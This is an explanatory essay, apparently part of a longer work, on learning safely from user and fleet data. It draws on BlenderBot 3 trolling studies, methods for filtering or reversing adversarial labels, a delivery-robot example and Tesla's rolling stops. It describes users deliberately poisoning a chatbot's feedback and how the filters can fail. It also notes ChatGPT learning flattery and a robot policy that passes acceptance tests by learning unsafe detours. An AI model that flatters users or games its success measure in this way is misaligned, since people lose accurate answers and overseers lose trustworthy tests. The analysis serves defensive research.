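BlenderBot 3's users had to be adults and promise not to provoke offensive replies on purpose (Meta AI, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Within days, users were sharing bad replies anyway. In one screenshot described by Fortune (2022), the bot said Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". Users had prompted such replies but couldn't have taught the bot to give them, because Meta did not update the model online and planned to train it in large batches (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

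*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. About 30% of participants were abusive or tried to trip the bot up. The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety program flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. Paid raters judged 23% of people's messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the rest.

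Two findings support judging users by their records. Shuster and colleagues found that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. In a test by Ju and colleagues on 527 real messages to the bot, the soft per-user method picked out bad messages better than a filter that looked at each message alone.

However, people who were rude to the bot still mostly gave honest ratings. In adversarial conversations, paid raters approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked and 50% of those that users had marked inappropriate. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 44%. The gap is smaller for the rude users, but their ratings still carried a lot of information, and a company that threw out every rating from anyone who swore would lose most of that information.

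Filtering users also helped much less than paying people to label the data. The reward model that Xu and colleagues trained on users' ratings was correct about replies 80.7% of the time, or 82.0% after they removed suspicious users' ratings. Training on paid workers' labels raised this to 88.8%, with only about a quarter as many labels. The test favoured the paid labels somewhat, because paid workers had also supplied the test's correct answers.

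Selection mattered a great deal when the researchers trained the chatbot itself. Adding everything people had typed lowered the share of its replies that the reward model judged good from 82.9% to 79.0%. Using the bot's own replies instead, sorted into good and bad by the reward model, raised the share to 90.4%. The same reward model sorted the data and marked the results, which favours the method. But human evaluators also rated the final version higher, judging 94.4% of its replies good, against 85.3% for the original BlenderBot 3.

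Sorting the training data for quality did not make the bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, a small version of the model gave safe replies 64.2% of the time before training on the sorted data and 59.8% afterwards. The researchers raised the figure above 99% only by separately training the model to change the subject in unsafe conversations. Likewise, a robot company that selects recordings of successful deliveries isn't necessarily selecting safe ones.

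### When trolls outnumber everyone else

Ju and colleagues' filters compare each user with a model trained on all users' labels. If most users are trolls, the model learns the trolls' labels and honest users look suspicious.

Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, avoids this problem by having several people rate each message. Latent class analysis, a statistical method, then uses only these ratings to sort the messages into two groups and estimate how each person tends to rate each group. If a troll reliably gives the wrong answer, the method can reverse the troll's labels and use them.

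To see why, suppose a rater is wrong with probability $e$, whether the message is safe or not. One label from that rater should shift the log-odds that a message is unsafe by

$$\pm\log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

with a plus sign if the label is "unsafe". For an honest rater who is wrong 5% of the time, the shift is about 2.9. For a troll who is wrong 95% of the time, it is 2.9 in the other direction, which is just as much evidence. For somebody who labels at random, it is zero.

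Ilagan simulated 50 users who each labelled about 20 of 200 messages, giving each message five labels. In the most extreme test, 90% of the users were trolls. When the trolls reversed 95% of their labels, latent class analysis was still highly accurate, while a majority vote would have been right only about 2% of the time. When the trolls instead chose 95% of their labels at random, latent class analysis became highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

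Trolls who label at random do more damage than trolls who reverse labels only when the training method tries to work out each person's habits. Ordinary training treats every label as correct, and a random label is right half the time. In Ju and colleagues' experiments without a filter, random trolls caused an error rate of 16%, about half the 31% caused by trolls who reversed labels.

A disciplined campaign could therefore be easier to correct than a chaotic one, as long as its members are consistent. A troll who rates honestly on every subject except one would be much harder to model. Latent class analysis also doesn't by itself identify which of its two groups is the safe one. Ilagan assumes it is the larger group, reasoning that any decent chatbot is safe more than half the time.

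| Method | What has to be true of honest users | What has to be true of trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Score each example | They supply most of the labels | Their labels look wrong one at a time |
| Score each user | They supply most of the labels | They offend repeatedly under one identity |
| Latent class analysis | They rate messages that others also rate | They are consistent, though they can be the majority |

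### Whom should a fleet operator trust?

None of these papers tested a robot or a vehicle. To use the methods on a fleet, an operator first has to decide what takes the place of a user.

Scoring the machine that made a recording makes sense for a private car with one regular driver. It works less well for our delivery robot, which meets hundreds of strangers a day, because the robot's score averages over all of them. If its recordings normally score 0.9 and a prankster's staged one scores only 0.2 by itself, the soft method with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the staged one 0.55, which is above the threshold in the earlier example. Scoring robots is better for finding hardware problems such as a dirty camera.

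Scoring places would catch the teenagers who surround a robot on the same corner every Friday. It would also penalise a corner with an unusually high kerb, where the robots most need to learn. Customers have accounts, as a chatbot's users do, but somebody who orders a parcel once a fortnight will take months to build up a record. Passers-by have no accounts, and the company could recognise them across recordings only with something like face recognition, which most cities would probably not want on delivery robots.

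The methods are best suited to the staff who take control of robots and correct them. The company knows who they are, each makes many corrections, and several can correct the same kind of mistake. If one person's corrections repeatedly differ from everyone else's, a supervisor can watch the recordings and find out why.

An operator could score all four and hold back a recording if any score is low, but this would raise the number of false alarms. If each score wrongly flags 5% of good recordings, independently of the others, together they wrongly flag about 19%.

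The operator also needs a substitute for agreement among users. A second robot can check whether a gate is closed, a sensor in the parcel compartment can confirm that the parcel has gone, and two staff members can label the same recording. But agreement between robots is weaker evidence than it looks. Twenty robots that pass the same fake roadworks will all confirm that the roadworks exist. The robots also share one policy, so if they all respond the same way, they may only be repeating the same mistake.

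Rare events are the hardest to handle. A filter like those of Ju and colleagues would remove many of them as suspicious, while the formula in *SOP* would use more of the new data. Neither response is always right, so a company with few surprising recordings could have a person review each one before the next training run.

### A bad lesson in a successful delivery

A troll's message to a chatbot often contains a word that a filter can catch, but a scene staged for a robot has no such marker. The camera images are real, the recording accurately shows how the robot moved, and the label may also be correct.

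Suppose a resident keeps leaving bins across the pavement outside a block of flats. Some robots wait and then call for help. Others roll down into the cycle lane, pass the bins, return to the pavement and deliver the parcel on time. The company trains its policy to copy successful deliveries, which it defines as deliveries made on time and without human help. In one month the fleet records the following:

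| | Deliveries | Successes that the policy copies |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement clear | 99,750 | 97,000 |
| Blocked elsewhere, robot waits | 200 | 20 |
| Blocked by the resident, robot waits | 20 | 0 |
| Blocked by the resident, robot uses the cycle lane | 30 | 30 |

The 30 trips through the cycle lane are only 0.03% of the month's deliveries. But they make up 60% of the successful deliveries in which something blocked the pavement, so the policy may well learn to use the cycle lane to get round obstacles.

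Most of the checks would miss this. All 30 success labels are correct, and a model trained on other robots' data would assign the same ones. The robots have good records, and the customers did nothing wrong. Somebody who watches the last ten seconds of each recording will see a parcel outside the right door. The new policy may even score better on the acceptance test, because robots that use the cycle lane deliver more parcels on time, and the danger would not show up until one of them met a cyclist.

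The company could catch all 30 trips by comparing each robot's route with a map of where it may drive, much as Waymo's Critic looks for broken traffic laws, but someone has to think of that rule in advance. A more general check would look at how robots succeed as well as how often. Thirty trips with the same detour on one street would stand out, and so would the 20 calls for help from the same place.

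The resident may have no interest in what the robots learn. There may not even be a resident, since a builder's skip that blocked the pavement for a month would produce the same recordings, and no method of detecting trolls would help in that case.

### Labellers who all follow the same instruction

Human reviewers can notice a robot in the cycle lane even if nobody has told them to look for one. Paid labels also gave the best results with BlenderBot 3. But labellers get tired, misunderstand things and make mistakes. A remote assistant who had only one question to answer wrongly told a Waymo taxi that a school bus was not showing active signals.

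The usual protection is to have several people label each example and to test the labellers. When Ju and colleagues had workers label real conversations, three people judged each message. They also slipped in a test conversation they already knew the answer to, and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. These checks catch carelessness and probably most sabotage by individuals.

A curated pipeline can't catch an error in the instructions given to its labellers. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla employees who labelled videos. Some said Tesla had told them to ignore signs banning U-turns or right turns on red. Tesla reportedly wanted the software to "drive like a human, not a robot that's just following the rules". Quartz quotes a former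 worker who called this "a driver-first mentality".

If the workers' account is right, three labellers who followed the instruction would have agreed perfectly, and a labeller who took the sign seriously would have failed a test question written to the same instruction. One manager's decision could also affect far more labels than any troll could.

### How Tesla's cars came to roll through stop signs

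Most drivers do not stop completely at stop signs. A car that learns from them can pick up the habit without anyone attacking the system, as ChatGPT learned flattery from users who liked it. However, Tesla at first programmed its cars to make rolling stops, so not every rolling stop by a Tesla is evidence that the car learned from drivers.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a "rolling stop" feature that Tesla released in October 2020 to testers of its Full Self-Driving software. The feature let the car pass through a junction where every road had a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions were met, including that the driver had enabled the feature, the car had detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians nearby, and no road at the junction had a speed limit above 30 mph. Tesla deliberately designed the car to do this, so drivers' data did not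 cause the behaviour.

Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in January 2022 to disable the "rolling stop" feature, and said it knew of no collisions the feature had caused. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* calls the recall proactive, although the company decided on it the day after its second meeting with the regulator that month. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 cars over several kinds of unsafe behaviour around junctions, including incomplete stops.

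Version 12 of Tesla's FSD software, which Elon Musk demonstrated in a live broadcast in August 2023, introduced learning. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Musk's claim that the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. It had learned from videos of people driving. At one stop sign, the car slowed but rolled over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who was in the car, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop. According to Musk, Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

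Elluswamy's figure depends on what Tesla counts as a stop, which Kothari doesn't report. If the figure is roughly right, 10,000 randomly chosen recordings of drivers at stop signs would include 50 full stops. To make full stops half of the training examples, Tesla would have to use each of those 50 recordings 199 times as often as each of the others, or add recordings of full stops from elsewhere.

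The filters that worked against trolls would make this worse. A model trained on the whole fleet would predict that cars roll through stop signs, so a filter based on it would flag the driver who always stops. Latent class analysis would sort the recordings into rolling and stopping, and under Ilagan's assumption that the larger group is the good one, it would keep the rolling. Adding more drivers wouldn't help, because honest drivers roll through stop signs too.

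It is debatable whether a slow rolling stop at an empty junction is dangerous. The seven conditions suggest that Tesla's developers had thought about when it would be safe. A policy that learns rolling stops by copying drivers might learn their caution too, but it wouldn't necessarily respect those conditions, because drivers also roll through stop signs when they're late or haven't seen a cyclist.

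Tesla faces the same choice with speed limits. In *Article 39*, a page supporting its application for European approval, Tesla describes its network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans". It asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic. As evidence, it examined 708 European samples in which its software had exceeded the limit, and reports that in 98% of high-speed cases the car went no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. Matching traffic may well be safer than driving much more slowly, but if all the other drivers are speeding, a car can pass this test by speeding too.

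American regulators are still looking at how the software handles traffic laws. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla about alleged traffic violations by cars with Full Self-Driving engaged. Such violations could come from habits the software learned from drivers or from a failure to detect a sign or signal.

The law requires drivers to stop at stop signs regardless of what most drivers do, and regulators could hold Tesla to that standard. But no law specifies exactly how close a delivery robot may pass to somebody with a pushchair. If people learn to step aside for the robots, the recordings will show that squeezing past works.
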